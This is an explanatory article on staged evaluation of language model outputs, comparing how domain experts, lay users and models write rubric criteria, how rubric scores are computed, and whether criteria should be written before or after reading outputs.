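# Combining Expert, Lay and Model-Written Criteria in Staged Evaluation of Language Model Outputs

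## What is staged evaluation, and who takes part?

Staged evaluation is a method of judging the text that language models write. The people running it divide the work among professionals in the relevant field, ordinary users and language models, and decide beforehand when each will contribute. The term comes from Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026). For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, they asked dietitians, mathematics teachers, people who had sought nutrition or tutoring help, and five language models what a good answer should contain.

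A language model receives a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and returns text, called its output. Staged evaluation deals with open-ended outputs, such as dietary advice, a legal memo or an explanation of quadratic equations. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but no key can cover every good and bad answer to an open-ended question. Two good dietitians may answer the same question differently and both be right, while a third answer reads just as well but would make a patient ill.

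### From counting words to written criteria

Researchers long scored even open-ended text against a reference, which was one good answer written by a person. A program counted the words and short runs of words that the output shared with the reference. The best-known metrics of this kind are BLEU, which began in machine translation, and ROUGE, which began in summarization. They cost almost nothing to run. *Text Generation* (2024), a systematic review, lists such metrics as the most common way of evaluating generated text.

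*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) uses a conversation about evening plans to show what goes wrong. One speaker suggests a movie. In the reference reply, the other speaker hates the idea and wants to do something active. The model's reply happily accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are normal, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

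The same researchers compared the metrics with human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score reached a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.95, so the judges agreed on what a good reply was. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports correlations with human ratings below 0.2 for every word-overlap metric in a later contest among systems that turn data into sentences.

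A person, or increasingly a language model acting as an automated judge, can read an output and give it an overall score, such as 7 out of 10. Either can recognize a good answer in unfamiliar words. But *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) points out that one number seldom explains what the answer lacked or how to fix it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also warns that when a model scores directly from 1 to 5, its scores may cluster on a single value such as 3.

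This is why evaluators moved to written criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) date the start of this move to the years up to 2023, when models had become good enough to apply explicit standards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence that written criteria help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, they paired health answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions and had automated judges score both. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had criteria written for that question, and the smaller judges improved most. Spotting a deliberately altered answer is probably easier than ranking two genuine attempts, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary use.

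### Criteria and rubrics

A criterion is one written statement that an output can satisfy or fail, for example "The answer gives the amount of added sugar per serving." A rubric is a set of criteria that graders use together to score an output, sometimes with weights that make some criteria count more than others. In education, where the word comes from, a rubric also describes what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion, and a list of yes-or-no items is called a checklist. Language model researchers mostly ignore this distinction, and much of what they call a rubric is a checklist.

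Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives a single score for the output as a whole. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each quality separately, perhaps 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for clarity. A yes/no rubric, which Chen and colleagues call atomic, divides quality further into statements that are each true or false of the output.

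Yes/no criteria are popular because they leave a judge less room for inconsistency. Rao and Callison-Burch tested an automated judge on 100 invented chatbot conversations with known labels. The judge chose the correct label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level in only 38% to 58% of cases, though it was within one level in 85% to 93%. Factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion in the set, so the difference may be due as much to what the criteria measure as to their format.

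Advice conflicts on how finely to divide grading criteria. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a separate automated judge grade each dimension of a task. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested several arrangements on student essays, biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. The judge's grades were generally closer to the experts' when it received the whole rubric at once than when a model had split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. This is evidence against automatic splitting more than against separate criteria as such. Where the rubric already consisted of definite items, marking them one at a time had no consistent advantage. Splitting may also hurt on some tasks because a judge that looks at one item at a time can overlook what the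 answer as a whole leaves out.

Rubrics can also be general, applying to a whole family of prompts, or prompt-specific, applying to only one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has a mostly general rubric, with 93 criteria that apply to every task and 36 that apply only where relevant. Rao and Callison-Burch use ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants in which each of the 65 questions has its own rubric. Experienced AI researchers wrote the 931 criteria, about 14 per question.

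The extra labor seems to improve results. Dhole had automated judges choose between a physician's answer to a health question and a bad answer. They chose correctly most often with criteria written for that question, and a set of 37 criteria shared across many questions also beat having no rubric. With coarser criteria, the judges often passed both answers, which produced a tie. The test favored question-specific criteria, because the bad answers came from a model following criteria for other questions, and question-specific criteria are almost bound to catch that fault. But Gunjal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on rubric scores. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones because it missed what each prompt required.

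### Turning criteria into a score

The usual way to get one number from a rubric is to add up the weights of the criteria that the output passed and divide by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues write this as

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the output passes it and 0 if it fails. Suppose a shopper who wants to eat less sugar asks a model whether a certain breakfast cereal is a good choice, and the evaluator has this (invented) rubric:

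| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States correctly whether the cereal is high in added sugar | 5 | Pass |
| Suggests an alternative with less sugar | 3 | Fail |
| Uses words that a shopper would understand | 2 | Pass |

The output earns 5 + 2 = 7 points out of 10, a score of 0.7. Dividing by the total keeps scores comparable when one prompt has three criteria and another has twenty.

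Some rubrics also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. *RAR^2* (2026) sets out the convention of subtracting penalties from the points earned but leaving them out of the total possible points. If the cereal rubric had a penalty of 4 for inventing a nutrition figure, and the output invented one, the score would drop to (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Rao and Callison-Burch raise any score below zero to zero. Gunjal and colleagues avoid penalties by wording such criteria positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that an output earns points for meeting them.

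Under this formula, easy points can make up for a critical failure, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. An output that gets the sugar wrong but passes the other two criteria scores 0.5. If the rubric gains five easy criteria worth 1 point each, such as "addresses the question" and "is free of spelling mistakes," and the output passes them all, its score rises to 10/15, or 0.67, though the advice is just as wrong. One remedy, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), is a gate that sets the whole score to zero if the output fails any criterion marked as essential, or only partly satisfies two or more of them.

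An evaluator can also give the judge all the criteria with their importance and ask for one overall score, instead of calculating it. In the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, this did better overall than fixed weights, but nobody can then trace the score back to particular criteria.

### Who does what, and when

An evaluation involves four jobs: writing the criteria, applying them to outputs, checking the grades against people's if a model applies the criteria, and revising criteria that turn out to be wrong. "Experts evaluated the system" can mean that experts did any or all of these. For example, according to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a well-known medical test. An automated judge then applies them. A HealthBench score is therefore based on doctors' standards, though a doctor may never have read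 the answer being scored.

Researchers check the judge by having people grade the same outputs and counting how often the two agree. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with university chemistry exams that human graders had already marked against yes/no criteria. Their judge agreed with the human graders in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% after it had seen five marked examples. Comparing two automated judges is a weaker check because it doesn't show how often both are wrong. On ResearcherBench, two judges from different companies gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria.

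Revising an evaluation can change its results substantially. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including grading that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team repaired the test and used a less restrictive software setup around the model, it scored 95%.

Domain experts, lay users and language models can do these jobs. A domain expert has trained and works in the field that the output is about, such as a dietitian for the cereal question. A lay user, such as the shopper, would use the output but has no professional training in its field. Criteria written by experts make an expert rubric, and criteria written by a model make a generated rubric. Lay users can write criteria too. Any of the three can also grade, and a lay user who grades is called a lay rater, while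 a model that grades is called an automated judge. Graders don't need criteria if they only choose the better of two outputs, a method called comparative judgment. A second model can help with checking by flagging verdicts that look doubtful, but comparing verdicts with human judgments requires people.

Evaluators write before-output criteria from the prompt alone. For example, a dietitian who has read only the shopper's question can ask for a correct statement about sugar. Evaluators write after-output criteria once they have read the model's answers. If one answer recommends a cereal full of almonds without mentioning allergies, the dietitian might add a criterion about allergies that they hadn't thought of before. Researchers use the term "criteria drift" when grading outputs changes a person's standards in this way.

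Each source of criteria has a practical weakness. Expert time is scarce. Dhole describes writing a rubric for every prompt as tedious and mentally demanding even for a specialist, and Dev and colleagues call the cost of human grading one of the main bottlenecks in evaluation. Lay users are easier to find but miss technical errors. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people who used ChatGPT could generally tell when it was wrong if they knew the subject, while one participant relied on whether the wording seemed weird. Models are fast and cheap, but they may share the faults of the models they grade. Chen and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which automated judges favored outputs from their own model family even on fully objective criteria, and marked wrong answers as satisfactory up to 50% of the time.

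## How do the criteria of experts, lay users and models differ?

Szymanski and colleagues gave experts, lay users and models the same prompts and compared the criteria they wrote. The study first appeared in October 2024, and the final version was published in April 2026 at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference. Experts wanted particular facts and methods, lay users wanted answers they could follow and act on, and models mostly wrote criteria about things the prompt had already mentioned. Some of these differences are large and appear in both fields studied, but others are based on only a handful of criteria.

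### Twenty people, five models, six prompts

The two fields were nutrition and math teaching. The experts were five registered dietitians, who averaged twelve years of experience, and five licensed math teachers, who averaged eight. The ten lay users had either consulted a dietitian or nutritionist, or been helped as students by a tutor or teaching assistant. Only one participant, a lay user, had written evaluation criteria before. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic.

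Each field had three scenarios, written as user messages. In nutrition, someone watching their blood sugar asks about a cinnamon breakfast cereal, a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease (chronic gut inflammation) asks what to eat and avoid, and a 230-pound man asks which diets would help him lose weight. In math, one student is stuck on an equation with fractions and wants hints but not the answer, another wants feedback on a faulty solution to a problem about two cars, and a third doesn't understand when or why to use the quadratic formula.

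Participants worked alone in 90-minute video interviews. For each scenario, they spent about 10 minutes reading the prompt and writing criteria. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three outputs, one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and could reword their criteria or add new ones. The models went through the same two steps. Three researchers sorted all the criteria by hand into topics, such as diet safety or visual formatting, and counted them.

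### What each source asked for

These criteria come from three of the scenarios (some are shortened):

| Scenario | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | Gives a fluid goal in ounces: body weight in pounds divided by two | Includes a basic definition of Crohn's disease and its impact | Offers clear, actionable dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's |
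| Weight loss | Does not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Contains examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans |
| Hints in algebra | Offers other approaches, such as looking for common denominators immediately | Walks the student through from the start and shows where they are | Gives guidance without solving the whole problem for the student |

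The experts supplied knowledge that was not in the prompt. For the cereal question, one dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value (the reference amount on US food labels) for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and for protein. Teachers named the student's exact mistake. Experts also wrote criteria about the person asking. Dietitians wanted the answer to find out the user's dietary history, state of mind and preferences, because even correct advice doesn't help a user who won't follow it.

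Lay users wrote criteria about what they would need themselves, such as whether every ingredient is listed and whether the food is within their budget. They asked for plain language, and for headings, bullet points or pictures.

The models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the prompt. The algebra student had asked for hints without the answer, and the model's criterion turns that request into a rule. Staying this close to the prompt can be a problem. In the weight-loss row, the model's criterion looks like a broader version of the dietitian's, but it only works if the grader already knows which diets are harmful. An automated judge that does not classify ketogenic diets as harmful would pass an answer that recommended one. Something similar happened in the study when one output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling. A dietitian added a criterion against both, but the models did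 not flag them.

The dietitian's criterion is easier to apply, but it is one dietitian's opinion. The participants worked separately, and the researchers did not ask the other four whether they would also rule out intermittent fasting.

### What the counts show

The researchers also published the average number of criteria that each source wrote on each topic. Here is a selection, with the number written before seeing outputs first and the number added or reworded afterwards second:

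| Topic | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: dietary information | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| Nutrition: diet safety | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Nutrition: personalization | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.4 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
| Nutrition: understandable output | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
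| Math: concepts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 4.2 → 2.2 |
| Math: justification and reasoning | 5.6 → 4.6 | 5.6 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 4.2 |
| Math: interactive questioning | 0.8 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0 → 0.4 |
| Math: visual formatting | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |

Each average covers five people or five models, so 0.2 represents a single criterion from one of them. The second number counts only new and reworded criteria, so it can be lower than the first even if nobody withdrew a criterion.

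The clearest difference is in criteria about follow-up questions. From the prompts alone, the five dietitians wrote 13, while the lay users and models wrote none. The models also wrote none about interactive questioning in math until they had seen outputs. A dietitian would want to question a new client before giving advice, but the models wrote criteria as if the user's message were the only information available. The lay users also wrote no criteria about whether the diet was safe, even though they had consulted a nutrition professional themselves.

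The models wrote twice as many criteria on dietary information as the dietitians did. That doesn't necessarily mean their rubrics were stricter, because a request for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar counts the same as an exact limit.

The counts also support only part of Szymanski and colleagues' conclusion that lay users emphasized layout and understandability more than experts and models did. Lay users did write more criteria about layout, at least before anyone had seen an output. But in both fields the models started with more criteria about understandable output than the lay users, and the dietitians wrote the most after reading the outputs. Experts also didn't write more criteria about personalization than models, so if they were better at fitting an answer to the person, the difference is in the content of their criteria rather than the number. On the largest topic in math,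 justification and reasoning, the three sources had nearly equal numbers of criteria from the start.

### What changed once they had read the outputs

Experts, lay users and models all kept writing criteria in the second step, and the researchers describe the totals as similar to those in the first. That description is fair for the experts, whose totals across topics rose from 22.4 to 25.6 criteria per dietitian and from 14.4 to 17.4 per teacher. It is less accurate for the lay users in nutrition, whose total fell from 19.2 to 14.0, and for the models in math, whose total fell from 25.8 to 17.6.

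Experts and lay users both used the outputs to find faults. When one output called a cereal's added sugar "likely high," a dietitian added that the answer should simply say "high" if it is above 20% of the daily value. Another wanted opinionated text removed. Lay users also noticed gaps, but more often in how the answer explained things. One asked which diets were for losing weight and which for building muscle, and another wanted the answer to leave the last part of a math problem to the student.

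The models added criteria that described what the outputs already contained, but none about errors or omissions. Their instructions may partly explain this. Interviewers asked participants to note what they liked, disliked or would change, whereas the models were told only to refine their criteria or create new ones after reviewing the outputs, not to look for mistakes.

The three sources also began to write criteria for the same things. One output opened by stating that the cereal was a poor choice and why, and a dietitian then wrote that an answer should make this clear right away. After reading an output with a worked quadratic equation, a teacher and a model both wrote criteria for that kind of breakdown. Models also added points that experts had thought of unprompted. A dietitian's criteria included the cereal's sugar content from the start, but a model's did so only after an output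 had mentioned it.

Szymanski and colleagues call this convergence. They show it with examples but do not measure it, and the counts support it only in some cases. In math, all three sources wrote more about formatting after reading the outputs. In nutrition, the experts took up understandability and formatting, while the models wrote less about both. So much of the convergence is experts adopting lay users' concerns. This may be because the experts had already written down what they knew about the subject and had only presentation left to comment on.

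This kind of agreement is weak evidence that a criterion is right, because everyone had just read the same three texts. The researchers worry that criteria copied from outputs will reproduce the outputs' flaws. The first of their five guidelines for a staged workflow is to have experts write criteria before they see any outputs.

### When the sources contradict each other

Some of the new expert and model criteria conflicted. After reading the nutrition outputs, a model wrote a criterion requiring the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian wanted the term left out. In the algebra scenario, a teacher wanted the output to wait after the first step until the student had done it, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. In both cases the model's criterion required a more complete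 answer, while the expert wanted one that the reader could take in. No output could meet every criterion in a rubric that combined the two lists.

Always siding with the expert would not resolve every conflict, because the experts also contradicted each other. After reading the outputs on quadratic equations, one teacher wrote that the answer should not describe what the discriminant does (the part of the formula that shows how many solutions there are), while another wanted the answer to include the discriminant's implications.

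Programming teachers interviewed for *Partnering with AI* (2025) disagreed about feedback that a language model had written for students. Some found technical terms such as "stack overflow" too advanced, and others did not. Some liked hints that revealed a missing calculation, while others thought these gave away too much. The dietitian and the math teacher clashed with the models on the same two points, vocabulary and how much to reveal. On these questions, "the expert view" may depend on which expert the evaluator hires.

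Clinicians' rubrics can differ enough to change how outputs rank. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied a system that turns recorded consultations into chart notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric separately, and OpenAI's model o3 wrote a third. An automated judge scored ten notes per case with all three rubrics, and the researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

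For the first four versions of the system, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between the two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and the model's. A tau of 0.5 means that two rubrics put about three out of four pairs of notes in the same order, if there are no ties. For the last three versions, the median tau was 0.38 to 0.43 between the clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and the model's. By then most notes scored near the maximum, which makes any ranking less stable.

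So two experts' rubrics can disagree almost as much as an expert's and a model's. These figures may overstate agreement, because every rubric had to include the same two criteria, on completeness and on not repeating the chart, and the typical clinician's rubric had only five in total. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the clinicians' work. Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while stressing different things, so similar rankings don't show that the model's and the clinicians' rubrics required the same content.

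### Weaknesses of the comparison

The study by Szymanski and colleagues is small, as they acknowledge. Each group had only five people, so one talkative participant can noticeably shift an average. The three researchers settled the topics through discussion and do not report how often they would have assigned the same criterion to the same topic.

The lay users were also unusually well educated. Nine of the ten had university degrees, including all five in the math domain, where the scenarios are written in the voices of high school students. Actual students might have asked for different things than graduates who once had a tutor, or found it harder to say what they wanted.

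The models are more than two years old and are the most dated part of the study. The paper dates the criteria to August 2024, but the version names of the two Claude models carry an October 2024 date, so one of these dates must be wrong. Each model received one short instruction for each step, with no advice on what makes a good criterion. The instruction also required single-sentence statements that are true or false, while the people could write however they liked. This difference may have made the models' criteria sound more uniform.

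The researchers kept the instructions minimal so that the models' task would resemble the participants'. But a dietitian brings her professional perspective to the task even when the instructions are minimal. Newer methods give the model a perspective by assigning it a role. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), one prompt casts the model as a specialist with more than 15 years in the field and no tolerance for content that sounds plausible but is wrong. It has the model check whether an answer is outdated and whether it acknowledges the limits of the responding model's knowledge. A second prompt takes the perspective of a teacher. These prompts cover roughly the concerns that the 2024 models left out when their instructions didn't mention them.

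Treating five models as one source is also questionable, because an average over them could hide that one wrote much better criteria than the rest. Chen and colleagues describe GER-Eval, a study by Siro and colleagues in which generated rubrics were consistent within one model but varied considerably between models.

The researchers did not test whether any source's criteria lead to more reliable scores. A criterion with a percentage in it is probably better than a vague one, but the study can't show that evaluators would grade more accurately with it.

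### Do later studies agree?

Dhole compared model-written rubrics with those physicians wrote for HealthBench and found that models given no examples wrote criteria that were sensible but generic and underspecified.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that uses newer models and covers chat, coding, science, safety and instruction-following prompts. Two annotators separately wrote criteria from each prompt without seeing any outputs, and a senior reviewer combined their work into one rubric. Five existing methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of these human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human one. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That is too harsh, because the reviewer had cut the human rubrics down to the essentials, so a reasonable extra criterion would also count as unmatched.

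They also scored 574 human and 732 generated criteria for necessity and rigidity. Of the human criteria, 10.1% were unnecessary and 7.7% were extremely rigid, compared with 17.9% and 12.8% of the generated ones. These gaps are modest, and most criteria from either source were neither unnecessary nor extremely rigid.

Two individual cases show what goes wrong. One user asks, in effect, what $120,000 will grow to in 30 years. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it rewards an answer that invents a rate of 3% and penalizes one that asks. Models made the same omission in the nutrition study, where none wrote a criterion about follow-up questions. In the other case, a user wants code that converts every possible database query from one system to another. The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge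 that this is unrealistic. The generated rubric treats the task as feasible and requires a particular software library that the user never mentioned.

The annotators had instructions to look for requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Part of their advantage may come from those instructions.

The database case also complicates the claim that models write generic criteria, because the model required one named library. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports similarly excessive detail. When the newer model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote rubrics for sections of research papers, it produced long checklists of the claims, methods and results that each section had to convey. Sections that contained a condensed version of a whole paper scored well, and the model's own text scored higher than expert writers' text until the researchers optimized the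 instructions for writing rubrics.

So vagueness may have been specific to the 2024 models and the short instructions they were given. In both the older and newer results, models interpret the request literally and reward answers for covering everything. The algebra scenario also fits this pattern, since the model's criteria favored more steps and the teacher's favored fewer.

People also write generic criteria when they don't know the field. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. The three developers drafted criteria from best-practice guides on the internet and found the result generic. One guessed that such criteria would get an automated judge to six out of ten and that experts could raise it to nine.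 In workshops, teaching experts then made the criteria more descriptive. This suggests that generic criteria come from not knowing the field as much as from anything peculiar to language models, though the evidence is not fully independent of the CHI study because some researchers worked on both.

In the workshops, experts made only minor edits after seeing the chatbot's outputs and the automated judge's scores, whereas the dietitians and math teachers in the CHI study had added a great deal. The workshop experts could not see how a change in wording would affect the scores, which probably discouraged them. They were also editing someone else's draft instead of their own list.

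There is much less evidence about lay users' criteria. Two medical studies divided the criteria between experts and lay people in the same way, but the researchers chose the criteria for each group, so the results don't show what patients would have asked for. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how understandable, trustworthy and reassuring the answers were, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy, style and precision of language. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and ten lay people rated whether they could understand, trust and act on the answers.

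*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) offers better, though indirect, evidence from a course for learners of English, in which a language model commented on more than 20,000 essay drafts. Teachers rated comments against a rubric, and students could like or dislike them. The teachers' ratings and the students' reactions to individual comments did not overlap significantly, which suggests that the two groups valued different things. However, the average ratings were all between 4 and 5, which makes a relationship hard to detect, and most of the likes and dislikes came from the most active students.

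Experts may also know more than they can put into a criterion. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with math tutoring for young children. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write a different guide from examples of experts' actual replies to pupils. Novice tutors who used the model's guide came closer to expert quality than those who used the interview-based guide.

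GPT-4o also scored the replies and may have favored its own guide, although the researchers checked a sample of its scores against those of human tutors. The model also wrote a guide for tutors rather than a rubric. Still, the result suggests that the models in the CHI study, which had only a prompt to work from in the first step, might have written more like experts if they had seen how experts answer.

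## Should criteria be set before or after seeing outputs?

Researchers disagree about whether people should read outputs before writing criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues argue in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that nobody can write complete criteria without grading outputs. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write their criteria before any output can influence them. Both sides rely on small studies, which suggest that people learn from outputs but sometimes lower their standards to suit the outputs.

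### How EvalGen works

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic checks on a language model's outputs. An automated judge is itself a language model and makes the same kinds of mistakes as the model it grades, so someone has to check the judge. EvalGen does this in six steps:

1. The developer supplies a prompt and the outputs it produced. They can let GPT-4 suggest criteria from the prompt, write their own, or first grade at least five outputs.
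2. The developer edits, deletes and adds criteria, and decides whether program code or a language model should check each one. Code suits a word limit, while a model suits tone.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs.
4. While this is running, the developer marks outputs as good or bad with a thumbs up or down.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the candidate that best matches those grades. The developer can set a limit on how many good outputs a check may fail.
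6. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades, and the developer can then run them on every output.

The report card uses two measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. A check that failed everything would have perfect coverage and be useless, so the researchers combine the two measures into a score called alignment:

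alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

This is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so it is low when many good outputs fail, even if coverage is high.

The researchers tested EvalGen on descriptions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for 100 Amazon products. They judged 49 of the descriptions bad, often because they repeated a bad review or were too long. EvalGen's four checks failed about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions (a coverage of 0.73) and about 20 of the 51 good ones (a false failure rate of 0.39). Alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, was 66.5%. SPADE, an earlier, fully automatic method, chose nine checks with the same false failure rate but a coverage of only 0.49, for an alignment of 54.4%. EvalGen needed only 16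 graded outputs, while SPADE had the grades for all 100.

Even so, EvalGen's checks wrongly failed two in five good descriptions. On a second task, extracting facts from doctor-patient conversations, both methods had 48.3% alignment, although EvalGen needed fewer checks. The comparison also tests whether a person should help choose the criteria, not just when to set them. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so the result doesn't show that criteria written after grading are better than criteria written before.

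### Two kinds of criteria drift

The evidence on timing comes from a user study in which nine practitioners who had built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. The outputs came from a prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each in a sentence.

At first, criteria based on the prompt alone looked sufficient. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted, but many changed their minds after grading outputs. Shankar and colleagues, who coined the term "criteria drift", describe two kinds of drift and saw each in five participants.

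One way criteria change is that people add new ones after seeing a new type of bad output. A participant who graded outputs before choosing criteria found rules that were not in the prompt. Another, who chose criteria first, regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

The other kind is reinterpreting an existing criterion. One participant noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether removing the symbol was enough. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

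The researchers describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. They conclude that criteria cannot be completely settled in advance. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants were adapting their standards to the outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep arriving and the standards are never fully settled.

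That is a strong conclusion from nine developers and one short task. The dietitians in the CHI study could draw on professional standards, such as limits on added sugar, but picking names out of tweets has no obvious equivalent. The dietitians and math teachers also experienced drift, but the experts in the teaching-chatbot workshops changed little.

The two examples of reinterpretation also support different conclusions. The hashtag instructions were ambiguous from the start, and the outputs revealed the ambiguity. In the proper noun example, the participants relaxed the rule to fit what the model tended to do, without learning anything new about the task. The original rule may have been too strict to be useful, but the participants may also have simply accepted a lower standard.

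### The case for writing criteria first

Szymanski and colleagues explain this risk through belief updating, which means revising one's views in response to new information. An evaluator starts with some idea of a good answer, reads an output, and adjusts the idea toward whatever stands out. Evaluators who read the same output tend to adjust in the same direction because they notice the same features. The output then acts as an anchor, a starting point that later judgments stay close to.

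A flawed output can become the standard when criteria are written after seeing outputs. Suppose all three answers to the cereal question call the sugar content "a little high" when it is far above the recommended limit. A dietitian who has already written down the limit will fail all three, but one who reads the answers first might only require an answer to mention sugar, and pass them all.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors, because the evaluator needs some idea of what should have been there. The dietitians wrote most of their criteria about follow-up questions after seeing only the prompts. Attune is a tool that derives criteria from the texts it scores. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that Attune can find only qualities that at least some of the texts show, so its list of criteria may be incomplete.

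Evaluators can also choose criteria based on the scores they produce. In the chatbot study by Szymanski and colleagues, the technical lead described trying one criterion after another to see which ones gave the models different scores. This is a reasonable way to find useful criteria, but if a team tries enough of them, some will give two equally good models different scores by chance.

Education offers a precedent for writing criteria first. Assessment experts have long advised teachers to write the rubric before reading students' work, so that the first few essays don't shape the standard. Shankar and colleagues cite education for the opposite point, noting that instructors often update their rubrics as they come across common errors, and then regrade. Teachers can do both. If they write a rubric first and revise it later, they can compare the versions to see how reading the essays changed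 the criteria, which they couldn't do if they had started with the essays.

Szymanski and colleagues don't object to experts reading outputs later, if there is money for it. They recommend that experts read slowly, marking errors and noting missing information, because they think people who rate quickly are more easily influenced by the output. They have not yet tested this advice.

### Learning or overfitting?

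In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A criterion can overfit too, if it describes the outputs someone happened to read instead of what a good answer needs. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift in their own study was overfitting, but they can't determine this from their data.

The EvalGen study can't settle this question either. In both studies, most participants saw the same outputs. Neither study gave any group extra time to think without seeing outputs, so some of the criteria added later may have come from the extra time alone. A better experiment would give two groups outputs from different models and a third group only more time. Criteria that appeared in just one of the first two groups would probably be reactions to that group's outputs.

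Without such an experiment, an evaluator can ask a colleague who has read only the prompt whether a new criterion is reasonable. The annotators for RubricBench wrote entire rubrics from prompts alone, so judging one criterion is a small request. The colleague would probably accept a rule about whether "Nike" counts as a hashtag but reject "Most of the items must be proper nouns" and ask why it doesn't require all of them.

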